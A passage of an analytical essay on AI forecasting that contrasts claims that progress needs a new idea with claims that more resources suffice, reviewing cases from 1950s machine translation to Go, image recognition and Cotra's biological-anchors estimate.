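Bar-Hillel's opponents got the resources they wanted. He estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation research rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958, while the number of full-time researchers rose from about three to more than 200. He thought their quick early progress had misled them, because they had solved many problems but only the simplest ones. He called this the "80% fallacy", the assumption that the last 20 per cent of a task will take a quarter of the effort that the first 80 per cent took, when it may take many times as much.

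Erwin Reifler, who led a group in Seattle, believed in 1957 that it would not be "very long" before researchers solved the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages. This is too vague to test. He was more precise about a machine that would read whole printed pages, which he expected in about two years. Two years later, the best estimates Bar-Hillel knew of were that such a machine would take another five years.

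A group at Georgetown University claimed to have automated the translation of Russian chemistry papers. Bar-Hillel reports that most of the material in its demonstration had been prepared for the program beforehand, and that the output was much worse on a text that had been prepared less. He wanted the group either to publish the program or to let outsiders choose the texts. Tests of language models have the same problem when the questions leak into the training data.

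Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's criticism and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" and wishful thinking. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the American agencies funding the research, found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the American funding then stopped.

The optimists' resource claim failed, since more rules and larger dictionaries never brought programs up to the standard of a good human translator. Programs did reach a lower standard, and in the 1970s the US Air Force and later the European Commission began using a rule-based one called Systran. Bar-Hillel had made a more modest resource claim, that known methods could support a commercial service if a person corrected the output. He was right, although such a service came later than he expected.

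### Winograd schemas

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A translator into French has to know which, because the usual French word for a trophy is masculine and the one for a suitcase is feminine. This is very similar to Bar-Hillel's pen problem, except that researchers could write hundreds of schemas and count the right answers.

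Davis thought the Winograd Schema Challenge required some knowledge of the world and commonsense reasoning, and that computationally simple strategies, such as associations between single words, would not be enough. At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, large language models with extra training on similar sentences had scored above 90 per cent. Davis later co-wrote a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

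His claim about simple strategies was correct, because the programs that succeeded were nothing like a table of word associations. They relied on the Transformer and on training with large amounts of general text, and neither was available for this purpose in 2016. It is harder to say whether the models use common sense. The score was easy to check, but it measured less than Davis and others had hoped. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when a model had to get both sentences of a pair right, so some of the early success came from flaws in the test.

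### LeCun's table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example of something he thought text could not teach: when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so he said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

This is a very strong missing-idea claim, because it implies that no amount of computation would make the method work. It is also unusually easy to refute, and by 2023 GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's training data came from before September 2021, so the model probably did not get the answer from LeCun's interview. GPT-4 could also take in images, so it is an imperfect test of what a model can learn from text alone. But many texts describe people carrying trays, moving furniture and spilling drinks, and a model can learn from them that objects move with whatever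 supports them. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if the text states it.

LeCun made a more careful argument in the same conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He said most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, but a car could not learn to drive itself properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice, so "we're missing something". He suspected that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it. A language model can score every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000 words, but a video can continue in an unlimited number of ways, and he said nobody knew how to represent them all properly. So he thought machines lacked both a kind of data and a method for using it.

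His later statements are harder to test. Business Insider quotes him as saying that systems trained purely on text have no understanding of the real world. He said they can pass the bar exam but cannot load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. A robot that loaded a dishwasher after months of training would not refute this. At a trade show in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, he said there was "absolutely no way" that language models of "the type that we know today" would reach human intelligence. He could exclude almost any future model from this claim by calling it a different type.

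### Go after 2007

In November 2007, McCarthy wrote that Go exposed a "scandalous" weakness in people's understanding of how players think. He thought the missing idea was the human way of dividing a position into parts. He expected researchers to overcome the weakness sooner or later, but did not give a date or a standard of play.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its neural networks had learned from human games to suggest promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo used both to direct a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries only some lines of play and examines the promising ones more often.

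Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. A single network proposed moves and evaluated positions, and the search used it to find better moves than the network found alone. Training then adjusted the network towards the search's moves, which improved the next search, and this cycle repeated over millions of games. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the network's rating was only 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee.

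McCarthy was right that the Go programs of 2007 lacked something important, but it is less clear that they lacked an idea. Monte Carlo tree search dated from 2006, convolutional networks from the 1980s and learning by self-play from the 1950s. Even if someone had thought of combining them in 2007, as AlphaGo Zero later did, the computation would have been a serious obstacle. Estimates for training AlphaGo Zero exceed 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of November 2007, IBM's Blue Gene/L, managed 478 trillion operations a second on a standard test. At that rate, the training would have taken more than six years.

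Some evidence also supports McCarthy's reason. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. It usually won by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. A strong amateur learned to do this without a computer's help. A person who looked at the ring separately would have seen the danger. So programs became much better than people without fully acquiring the skill McCarthy described, and remained vulnerable where they lacked it.

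### Neural networks for images

The history of image recognition is usually told as a success for resource claims. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) reports that after Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on backpropagation, it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to make good use of it. Most researchers in the 1980s considered neural networks a dead end. The results they had seen gave some support to that view, but those results came from small networks.

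In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The training took less than a week on two graphics processors. The network had five guesses at what each new photograph showed, and all five were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time. For the next best entry in that year's contest, the figure was 26.2 per cent. The three wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster processors and larger collections of images.

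They gave no amounts or dates, but the prediction turned out well. By 2015 the winning entry failed only about 3.6 per cent of the time. This improvement still depended partly on a new idea. The winning network had 152 layers, and it trained well only because its designers at Microsoft had added connections that let information skip layers.

The 2012 network also differed from the networks of 1986 in more than size. Hinton has said in lectures that the earlier attempts had four problems: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose poor starting weights, and they used the wrong kind of artificial neuron. The first two problems called for more resources and the last two for new ideas. In one small experiment by Krizhevsky and his co-authors, the newer neuron made training six times faster. That speedup is useful but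 very small beside a factor of millions, so the added resources probably explain most of the improvement.

Opinion changed quickly after that. LeCun and Manyika (2026) recall that basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network within 18 months of the first papers that showed an improvement. In 2017 MIT Technology Review raised a different worry, that researchers might have got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation and progress might level off. One of its examples was that machines had trouble with sentences that require common sense. Two years later, networks trained by backpropagation scored above 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test understanding of such sentences.

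### Theorem proving and the Lighthill report

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems, predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. The best argument for optimism came in 1965, when John Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule of inference that a program can apply repeatedly. If a statement follows from a set of axioms in standard logic, a program that applies the rule systematically will find a proof after a finite amount of computation.

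The number of possible sequences of inferences can become enormous because it multiplies with each step of a proof, as the number of positions does with each move in chess. The applied mathematician James Lighthill called this growth the *combinatorial explosion* in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that it was a main reason AI had disappointed people. General-purpose programs did well on small problems but failed on larger ones unless their designers built in detailed knowledge of the subject. The Council cut most of its support for AI.

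The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, knew before Lighthill that exhaustive search was inefficient (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*). Many researchers had hoped that simple rules of thumb would keep the search under control.

Ten years passed without a computer proving the important new theorem that Simon and Newell had predicted. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, after about eight days of searching. The program used methods from the same family as Robinson's but handled equations much better. For mathematics more broadly, search needed better guidance. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped to reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a trained network to suggest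 proof steps, much as AlphaGo used one to suggest moves. Lighthill was right that faster machines alone would not make general search work, but he did not foresee that a program could learn what to try first.

### Richardson's weather forecast

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather before electronic computers existed. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), he divided the atmosphere over part of Europe into a grid and used the laws of physics to work out how the air in each cell would change. He tested the method using observations from the morning of 20 May 1910. His calculation showed the pressure at a point in Germany rising by 145 millibars in six hours, but the actual pressure had hardly changed.

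Richardson imagined 64,000 people calculating to keep up with the weather around the world. That is a resource claim, but more people would not have corrected his forecast. Surface pressure depends on the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows in than out. The difference is tiny compared with either flow. If 1,000 tonnes flow in and 999 flow out, a 1 per cent error in the outflow is about ten times as large as the real difference. In the atmosphere, wind and pressure are nearly in balance. Richardson's wind and pressure readings were too inaccurate to preserve that balance, so his equations produced violent waves that did not exist.

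The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation after adjusting the starting data to remove these waves. He kept the equations and the length of the forecast the same, and the predicted pressure changed by less than one millibar. This is close to a swap test, and it shows that Richardson's forecast failed because he had no good way to prepare the data.

He would have met another problem if he had continued. In 1928 Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that calculations of this kind become unstable unless

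Δt ≤ Δx/c

where Δt is the time between steps, Δx is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest waves. Otherwise a wave can cross more than one cell in a single step, and the errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Richardson's points were about 200 kilometres apart, and the fastest waves in his equations travel at around 300 metres a second, so his steps could last no longer than about 11 minutes. He had used three hours. A stable forecast would have taken about 16 times as many steps, and his 145 millibars came from a single step, before this instability could develop.

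Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann made the first successful computer forecasts in 1950 on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They used a simpler equation that leaves out the fast waves. This made the calculation much less sensitive to errors in the wind data and allowed time steps of up to three hours on a coarser grid. A 24-hour forecast still took about 24 hours to compute. The team needed the simpler equation, the stability condition, the computer and better observations of the upper air. Once computers were fast enough and meteorologists had learned to prepare the data, forecasters went back to equations much closer to Richardson's.

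### The verdicts sorted

| | Borne out | Not borne out |
|---|---|---|
| **An idea is missing** | Bar-Hillel: no high-quality automatic translation soon (1953), or without machines that learn (1960)<br>Lighthill: faster machines will not rescue general search (1973)<br>McCarthy: Go programs lack a mechanism (2007), if AlphaGo's method counts as an idea<br>Davis: word associations will not solve Winograd schemas (2016) | Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program will understand "pen" (1960)<br>Most researchers of the 1980s: neural networks are a dead end<br>LeCun: no amount of text will teach a model about the table (2022) |
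| **More resources will do** | Bar-Hillel: known methods plus a human editor can support a translation service (1960)<br>Krizhevsky and co-authors: faster processors and more images will reduce errors (2012) | Reifler and others: known methods will soon solve translation (1957)<br>Simon and Newell: a computer will prove an important theorem by 1968 (1958) |

Richardson belongs in neither row, because forecasting needed both new theory and more computation. Simon and Newell fit the second row only loosely, since they expected both programs and computers to improve.

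Among verdicts that a task needed a new idea, those that held up were mostly about particular methods or the near future, while those that failed ruled out every program, or a whole approach at any size. This is partly because a narrower claim is less likely to be false. But the difference matters in practice, because Bar-Hillel and LeCun both had good evidence for a narrow claim and then made a much broader one.

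We cannot use the table to work out how often each kind of verdict is right, because it contains too few cases and they are famous ones. People remember a confident "never" that turned out wrong much better than a cautious verdict that turned out right. Bar-Hillel's verdict of 1953, for example, is much less famous than his box-in-the-pen example. Suppose 100 experts say that a task needs a new idea, and 80 of them are right. If we remember half of the mistakes but only one in twenty of the correct verdicts, we will remember ten failures and four successes. The experts will seem to have been wrong 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

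Solved tasks are also overrepresented, because only a solution shows what was needed. Anyone who said "never" about a solved task is wrong by definition. A list of unsolved tasks would make the people who said "never" look better and those who promised early success look worse.

The classification also depends on what counts as an idea. McCarthy was right about Go only if a new combination of familiar parts counts, because nearly everything AlphaGo needed was already known in 2007. The same choice affects image recognition, where the 2012 network combined old methods with several small improvements. People can call those improvements engineering or the breakthrough, depending on whether they prefer resource claims or missing-idea claims.

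### Systematic studies of AI predictions

Collecting every available prediction can reduce the effect of selective memory. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

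These are poor results for anyone who gives a date, but they don't show whether missing-idea claims or resource claims do better. Armstrong and colleagues come closer to answering this by distinguishing "grind", which is hard work and resources applied with confidence that they will be enough, from "insight", which requires new and unexpected ideas. They argue that people can often predict how long grind will take, but that insight is much harder to predict. For example, nobody knows when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics.

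Two case studies by Armstrong and colleagues, one on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and one on the Dartmouth organisers, roughly correspond to the two kinds of claim. In 1965 Dreyfus argued that AI research repeatedly moved from early success to grand promises to disappointment, and that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of language. Armstrong and colleagues judge him remarkably perceptive about the programs of his time. But he also concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. The Dartmouth organisers had far better credentials but were much less accurate, so expertise would have been a bad guide to whom to believe.

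The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his predictions largely on the growth of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42 per cent of their assessments, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the assessors judged more than half of them clearly false. Predictions about computing power can therefore hold up better than predictions about what people will do with it.

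In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project examined what AI researchers said in the field's early decades. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that the best-known predictions make it seem greater than it was. This supports the suspicion that the famous failures are not typical.

Forecasts that fix the test and the date beforehand avoid most of these problems. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected 12.7 per cent, and Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent. The forecasters underestimated progress, but the result doesn't show whether they underestimated the effect of more computation, because Minerva was a large language model that also had extra training on mathematical text,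 wrote out its reasoning, and chose the most common of many answers.

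## Whether a missing idea puts a task out of reach

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and "therefore it cannot be predicted" when anyone would achieve it. This was more careful than concluding that success is a long way off, as people who say AI lacks an idea often do. Karl Popper had made the general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes it, and anyone who knew today what will be discovered tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

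Popper's argument is about what people will discover and has little bearing on when. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. And if the date of a discovery is unpredictable, "not for decades" is as unjustified a forecast as "next year". In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about his speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years later. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has been open since 1859. Deutsch's suggestion that we may lack only a single idea is compatible with either a short wait or a long one.

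To get from "an idea is missing" to "it is far off", we need evidence about how often ideas of that size arrive.

### A formula for the wait

Scott Alexander tried to supply this evidence in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asks how long the next advance as large as the one that produced them is likely to take. He relies on *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he gives even odds that another advance of that size will come within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance within three.

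These figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose that a years have passed since the last advance and T years remain until the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is a/(a + T). If we have no idea whereabouts in the gap we are, that fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if the fraction is at least a/(a + t), so

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

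With a = 9 and t = 3, this gives 3/12, or 25 per cent.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this kind of argument famous. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later. But the same reasoning gives an 80-year-old woman a 50 per cent chance of reaching 160. The reasoning fails for her because we know a lot about how long people live. The formula is therefore reasonable only when we know almost nothing except how long we have waited.

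The formula also gives long waits a high probability. With a = 9, there is a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander uses the formula to show that a missing idea is no reason to ignore the next few years. The long waits do not affect that argument, but they would weaken an argument that the idea will come soon.

### Testing the assumptions

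The answer depends heavily on which past advance we compare the missing idea with. The table shows the formula's results for four landmarks from Alexander's list, counting from 2026.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and more inference computation (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
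| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Alexander thinks the last row is irrelevant. He expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning, because the brain is a neural network. Someone who thinks deep learning itself was a mistake would choose the last row and predict a much longer wait. People who disagree about how much is missing therefore cannot use the formula to settle their argument.

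The choice of landmarks also depends on hindsight. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and in 2017 few people could have known how important the transformer would be. A comparable idea may already have been published without anyone recognizing its importance, in which case the wait is shorter than the formula suggests.

A different assumption about timing gives a similar range. Suppose that large advances arrive at random, on average once every m years, so the time already waited makes no difference. The chance of one within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/m). The gap between deep learning and the transformer was seven years, and m = 7 gives a 35 per cent chance within three years. If we include the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, the average gap rises to 25 years and the chance falls to 11 per cent. Alexander's 25 per cent is therefore reasonable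 but not at all precise.

Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore treats his estimate as an upper bound on the wait. This claim is too strong, because he has no measurement of how much harder the ideas are getting.

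A more serious gap in the argument is that an advance as large as the transformer may not be the one that general intelligence requires. The skeptics themselves say that every landmark on Alexander's list so far has left out something essential. If only one such advance in three would supply what is missing, the 25 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent, which is still too high to ignore.

### What a new method would inherit

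Even after someone has the idea, others have to build a large system with it. Alexander expects this to be quick because the large data centres now exist, whereas developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. He thinks that if somebody invents a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon train models the size of a human brain.

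The progress of reasoning models supports his view. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and within three months o3 had scored more than four times as high as o1-preview on the hidden ARC puzzles. But reasoning training is an addition to language models, so developers could use everything they had already built for those models.

A method that differs more from language models may be able to use the same computers but not the same data. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes companies that build *world models*, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Oliver Cameron, who runs one of these companies, compares current world models to GPT-2. World models need much more data to improve, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is far scarcer than text. Some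 startups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

The computers might not suit the new method either, if it needs long sequences of steps that depend on each other.

Alexander has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the formula. As long as language models keep improving with scale, he says, companies have no reason to risk much on alternatives. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will resume where it left off. So he would forecast by extending the current trend whether or not language models can reach AGI.

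This assumes that one of the available proposals works. Backpropagation became popular 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, although far fewer people were looking for solutions then. Transformer reports that three companies pursuing alternatives, World Labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, each raised about a billion dollars or more in 2026. This funding improves the odds that something useful is ready when companies need it, but it doesn't justify expecting a delay of only a few months.

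### Cotra's estimate of the computation needed

A forecaster can also treat the two claims as parts of one probability estimate, as Ajeya Cotra did for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defined TAI, or *transformative AI*, as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

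Her main estimates use this formula:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α is the number of training examples a model with P weights needs, based on how existing networks behave. H, the *effective horizon*, is how many subjective seconds the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

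H was her greatest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback at almost every word, while one learning to pick up new skills as people do might need months or years of experience for each piece of useful feedback. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

Cotra combined short, medium and long horizons with three other comparisons from biology. The weights in the table come from Cotra, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.

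| Hypothesis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| As much as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
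| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The last row includes the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough. Cotra thought someone could defend giving it a probability of 25 per cent, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50. Her main reason was that programs had already matched some animal abilities with far less computation than evolution used. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations. By her figures, evolution used that many in less than a second.

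She also distinguished two reasons why even the long-horizon estimate might be too low. Training might get stuck on poor solutions, as it did in the small networks that failed to learn multiplication, and fixing that would require a new idea. Or training might work but need far more computation than she estimated, in which case the problem would be a shortage of resources.

Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, prices would fall and spending would rise. According to Epoch AI, this gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. That leaves a 22 per cent chance that it does not arrive by 2100. Ten points of that come from the last row of the table, and the other 12 come from the case in which the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the budget allows.

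For the last row, Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI before 2100. She called this assumption somewhat conservative. It infers that an idea is far off because it is missing, which is the inference Alexander attacks. His formula gives an 89 per cent chance of another advance as large as the transformer by 2100. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought her model underestimated the chances of transformative AI at later dates, because researchers would probably have found ways to build it that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

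### How the estimate has held up

Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right to treat computation as the main driver of progress but put her central date, around 2050, about twenty years too late. He traces most of the error to algorithmic efficiency. She had expected the computation needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but later estimates put the factor at about 3. Computation itself also grew faster than she expected, so *effective computation*, which combines the two, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

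The yearly growth rate of effective computation strongly affects how long it takes to close a large gap. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon estimate is 3 × 10³⁴. Closing that gap takes about 21 years if effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and about 11 if it grows by a factor of 10.7. The analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later model of the same type and got a date of about 2030.

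We should not treat that date as a success for the method yet. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion, but that opinion could be wrong, and nobody has built the system that would show how much computation general intelligence requires. So far, events have tested Cotra's forecasts of growth but not her estimates of that requirement.

Her least accurate estimate was for algorithmic progress, which she wrote that she had spent less time on than any other main part of the model. Forecasters who treat computation as the main limit still have to predict how fast people will think of ways to use less of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the past improvement to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If this is right, this part of the forecast may be fairly steady. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest the opposite,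 because they trace most of the improvement to the transformer and one other change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that people cannot get good numbers by averaging guesses about something they don't understand, and that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on LessWrong, develops the first point. A rough estimate made by multiplying five guesses is useful if each is wrong by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, typically leaving the result wrong by a factor of 4.6. But if one guess has no connection with reality, neither does the product. The post gives the evolution estimate as an example, because more than 90 per cent of its computation comes from nematode worms.

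Alexander replies that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the central date. That is a fair defence of the date but not of the method, since nothing guaranteed that they would cancel. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for the more modest purpose of setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

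On Yudkowsky's second point, the two sides disagree about whether the new paradigm has already come. The LessWrong post says that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change he predicted, because they let developers improve results by spending more on inference. Alexander considers them important but too small a change to count. A comment on the post takes a middle view, that reasoning saved about two years of progress but soon costs more than hiring people. The choice of landmarks is again the problem. Anyone who counts reasoning models as a new paradigm must accept that paradigms can arrive quickly.

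### Who thinks an idea is missing

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not specify a date or a budget, so respondents who chose "unlikely" could have meant that current approaches would never work or only that they would cost too much.

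Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Their review, which language models drafted and researchers at RAND directed and checked, sorts experts by what they think is missing:

- People who think current designs are enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- People who think it needs specific improvements to those designs expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.
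- People who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

The last group assumes in its dates that a larger missing idea means a longer wait. That may well be true on average, but the review describes these opinions without giving a separate argument for them.

A researcher can believe that current methods lack something essential and still expect the task to be achieved fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues report that LeCun considers language models incapable of human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer. He proposes replacing language models with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts how that description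 will change, so it can ignore details that do not matter instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved objects that it had not seen before. LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs to pursue this approach.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the scaling era with the 2012 image network AlexNet, now says the field is in "the age of research again, just with big computers". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games and beat Stockfish. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and in most of life it is much harder to say what should count as a reward.

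The heads of the leading laboratories are more optimistic about existing methods, to varying degrees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. He expects models that are good at programming and research to help build their successors. Demis Hassabis gives about a 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Both men run companies that raise or spend enormous sums on scaling, and the founders of the new startups have an equally clear interest in saying that scaling will not be enough.

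In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the chance that AI needs one at 90 per cent, while Alexander had said 60. Marcus also gave an 80 per cent chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to stored statements. He offered to admit in a video that he was wrong if a much larger GPT-3, with nothing else added, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

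Marcus's idea of a new paradigm is less demanding than the phrase suggests. He would accept a larger system that includes a language model as one component and can write statements to a memory and read them back. Many current systems keep notes in files and run programs, so he could claim that the shift has begun. Someone who credits scaling could point out that older models were not good enough to use such tools well.

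These estimates can be combined with Alexander's. Suppose we accept Marcus's 90 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of finding the missing idea within three years. The chance that a lack of ideas will no longer be the obstacle by then is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325

With Hassabis's 50 per cent estimate, the chance that no idea will be missing in three years is 62.5 per cent, assuming that one idea is enough. Most large advances may not supply the right idea, so we can lower the chance of finding it from 25 per cent to 8. The result is then about 54 per cent with Hassabis's estimate and 17 per cent for someone nearly sure that an idea is missing. Even that person should not be nearly sure that it will still be missing in three years.

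### Can computation find the idea?

All these estimates assume that people have to find the missing idea. McCarthy thought that an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that programs in 2007 were not yet good enough to start. If today's systems can do this, the two claims are harder to distinguish, because a known method for finding new methods is itself a known method. If it would find the missing idea after a finite amount of computation, the task also takes a finite amount, and the idea is out of reach only while the search needs more computation than is available.

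Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a program. The system runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve also found improvements that shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by about 1 per cent.

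More recent mathematical results are larger. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch. A computer has checked many of the proofs in those manuscripts, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

In each of these successes, a computer could check an idea with little computation and almost no risk of error, by counting multiplications or checking a formal proof, so the system could try a huge number of bad ideas. The search for general intelligence has no such check. To test a new way of training, somebody has to train a network with it. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 works and that each test takes 10²⁰ operations. The search then takes about 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as training GPT-3. If the idea only shows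 its advantage in a network as large as GPT-3, each test takes more than 10²³ operations and the search more than 10²⁷. Somebody also has to choose a test first, and it has to measure general intelligence rather than skill at the test.

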